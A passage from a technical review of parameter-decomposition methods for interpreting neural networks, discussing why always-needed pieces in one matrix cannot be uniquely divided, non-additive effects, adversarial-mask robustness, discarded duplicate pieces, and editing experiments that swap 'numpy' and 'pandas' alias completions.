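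Layer 2 attention helps the model tell which bracket to close. When Braun and colleagues removed its output pieces from the intact model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 and the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. Two later MLP pieces also raise the probability of ">". Removing one lowered that probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect is about a fifth larger than the sum of the separate effects, so each piece partly compensates for the loss of the other.

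Braun and colleagues think that any search that learns which parts to keep and simply masks the others is likely to produce misleadingly small circuits. They apply this criticism to much of the earlier research on circuits, but did not test any of those circuits. Wang and colleagues' circuit partly supports their view, since it passed the completeness test with random subsets but failed when a search chose the subset.

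### Pieces that are needed on every input

The definition of a permitted mask has a consequence for pieces that the network always needs. Suppose that two pieces of the same matrix have importance 1 on every input. Each mask is then 1 + (1 − 1)r = 1, whatever r is, so the two pieces are always present in full. They affect the network only through their sum:

S = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

Any other two rank-one pieces that sum to S would give the same output on every input and under every permitted mask. The reconstruction losses therefore constrain S but cannot determine how to divide it. This follows from the definitions, so better optimisation or more data would not change it.

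For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged has at least two equally good divisions:

| | First piece | Second piece | Output for the input (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | (a, 0) | (0, b) | (a, b) |
| Division 2 | ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) | ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) | (a, b) |

In the first division, each piece copies one of the numbers. In the second, one piece handles their average and the other their difference. A researcher who interpreted the pieces separately would describe two different mechanisms for the same matrix.

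The freedom grows quickly with the number of pieces. If U and V are matrices whose columns are the u and v vectors of k always-needed pieces, then for any invertible k × k matrix A,

UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ)

The columns of UA and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ form another k pieces with the same sum. A has k² entries, but k of them only move scale between a piece's two vectors, which leaves the piece unchanged. If the sum has rank k, this leaves k(k − 1) free choices, which is 2 for a pair and 2,450 for the 50 pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' toy network. They noticed that these pieces did not align with any particular set of directions, and considered this harmless because only the sum matters. Vigouroux and Sharkey likewise call the values of the individual pieces in such a group meaningless.

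The other losses only partly narrow the choice. The remainder loss depends only on the sum. The importance and frequency losses depend only on the importances, so they are equal for all divisions in which both pieces always have importance 1. They can be lower for one division than for another only if that division makes a piece removable on some inputs. If b is sometimes 0 in the example, the second piece of Division 1 is not needed on those inputs and its importance can fall to 0, while both pieces of Division 2 are still needed. The losses would then be lower for Division 1, but its second piece would no longer always be needed.

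Requiring each piece to have rank one rules out some divisions, such as giving half of S to each piece, but allows all of those described above. The attribution-based method's simplicity loss depended on the size of each component, so it could have made some divisions more likely than others, though not necessarily because they reflected separate functions. The two later methods dropped that loss. Vigouroux and Sharkey penalize the size of the vectors, but the penalty's strength falls to zero for any piece whose importance reaches 1 within the batch. So when a pair is always needed, how it is divided depends on the starting values and the course of training.

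In two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different starting values, the average similarity between matched pieces was only 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for the directions they read, where 1 is a perfect match. Vigouroux and Sharkey, who cite these figures, mention several other possible causes of the mismatch, including incomplete training, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of it comes from always-needed pieces.

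The argument applies only to pieces of the same matrix. It does not undermine Braun and colleagues' interpretation of the nearly always-active query and key pieces, because those belong to different matrices. The argument would matter for L3.Attn.o:806, the piece they call a "bias", if another always-needed piece shared its matrix. When several pieces of one matrix are always needed together, it is safer to interpret their sum as one component.

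### Adding up in the weights

All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms, and that removing a mechanism means shrinking its part of the weights towards zero. The effects of these parts need not add up, even though the weights do. Suppose two parts feed a ReLU neuron, one supplying +3 and the other −2, so that the neuron outputs 1. Removing the first part lowers the output to 0, and removing the second raises it to 3. The effect of each part depends on whether the other is present.

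The method can still classify both pieces as necessary, but it does not describe how they interact. Braun and colleagues suspect that training discourages complicated interactions, because many pieces would be hard to remove freely if they all depended on one another. Their preliminary measurements fit this idea, though they do not regard the evidence as definitive.

They also argue that working with weights avoids the need to choose a replacement value for an activation. This seems too strong, because removing a piece sets its output, (v_c·a)u_c, to zero, which amounts to a zero ablation of that output. If later layers rely on a constant that the piece supplies, the method will count that piece as needed on every input, even if it carries no information about any of them. The method is well suited to finding such constants, but an importance of 1 does not distinguish the pieces that supply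 them from pieces that carry information about the input.

### How much damage to allow

Complete robustness to adversarial masks is too strict a requirement. A network may contain many more mechanisms than neurons, and the unused mechanisms still add a little noise. Suppose that 1,000 unused mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Together they typically change it by about 0.3. An optimiser that removes only the negative contributions could raise the logit by about 5. To be robust to that mask, the method would have to treat hundreds of unused mechanisms as important.

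To limit this, Braun and colleagues make the optimiser use the same masks for every text in a batch. Masks that exploit the noise on one text should then fail on the others, while masks that expose a systematic fault should work on many. The evaluation with up to 320 steps used 128 texts at a time, so noise on individual texts is unlikely to explain the collapse.

There is no agreed level of robustness to aim for. Braun and colleagues suggest basing it on the ablations that people would actually perform, such as removing pieces that matter only for biology and checking that the model still works on other subjects. This is sensible for editing, but it makes a piece's importance depend on the purpose. The number of pieces "needed" to predict "her" depends on how strong the optimiser is and how much weight is given to using few pieces, so 150 is not a count of the mechanisms the model uses.

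### Duplicates among the discarded pieces

Adversarial masks do not solve the problem of redundancy. If the method keeps A in the OR gate and gives B an importance of 0, no permitted mask reveals that B was left out, because A is enough to produce the output whatever happens to B.

Removing only A, the piece that the method keeps, may also have no effect on the intact network, since B can replace it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair can make causal importance differ from causal dependence in this way. An importance of 1 means that the piece is needed when other pieces may be missing, not that the intact network would fail without it.

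A discarded duplicate could be a serious problem for someone trying to erase a fact from a model, because the model might still recall the fact after they remove the known pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried a test on their copying transformer that can find some of these duplicates, but it applies to so few pieces that finding none is weak evidence that a decomposition is complete.

### Edits and scale

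In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces involved in completing the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Removing the pieces specific to one completion erased it and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces write, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. The training losses did not reward the pieces for supporting such a swap, so its success is good evidence that they capture these associations. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey consider short memorised phrases like these relatively easy to edit.

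Braun and colleagues had a more mixed result when they edited one piece to make their model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made this change with fewer side effects, even though they had chosen the task to suit their method.

Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour takes less computation, which makes larger models more practical to decompose. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 pieces for CSS code, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. But their 12-layer model is about the size of GPT-2 small, and they decomposed it for only two prompts. Fully decomposing a frontier language model would mean scaling up by several orders of magnitude, and there would be no known mechanisms to check the result against.
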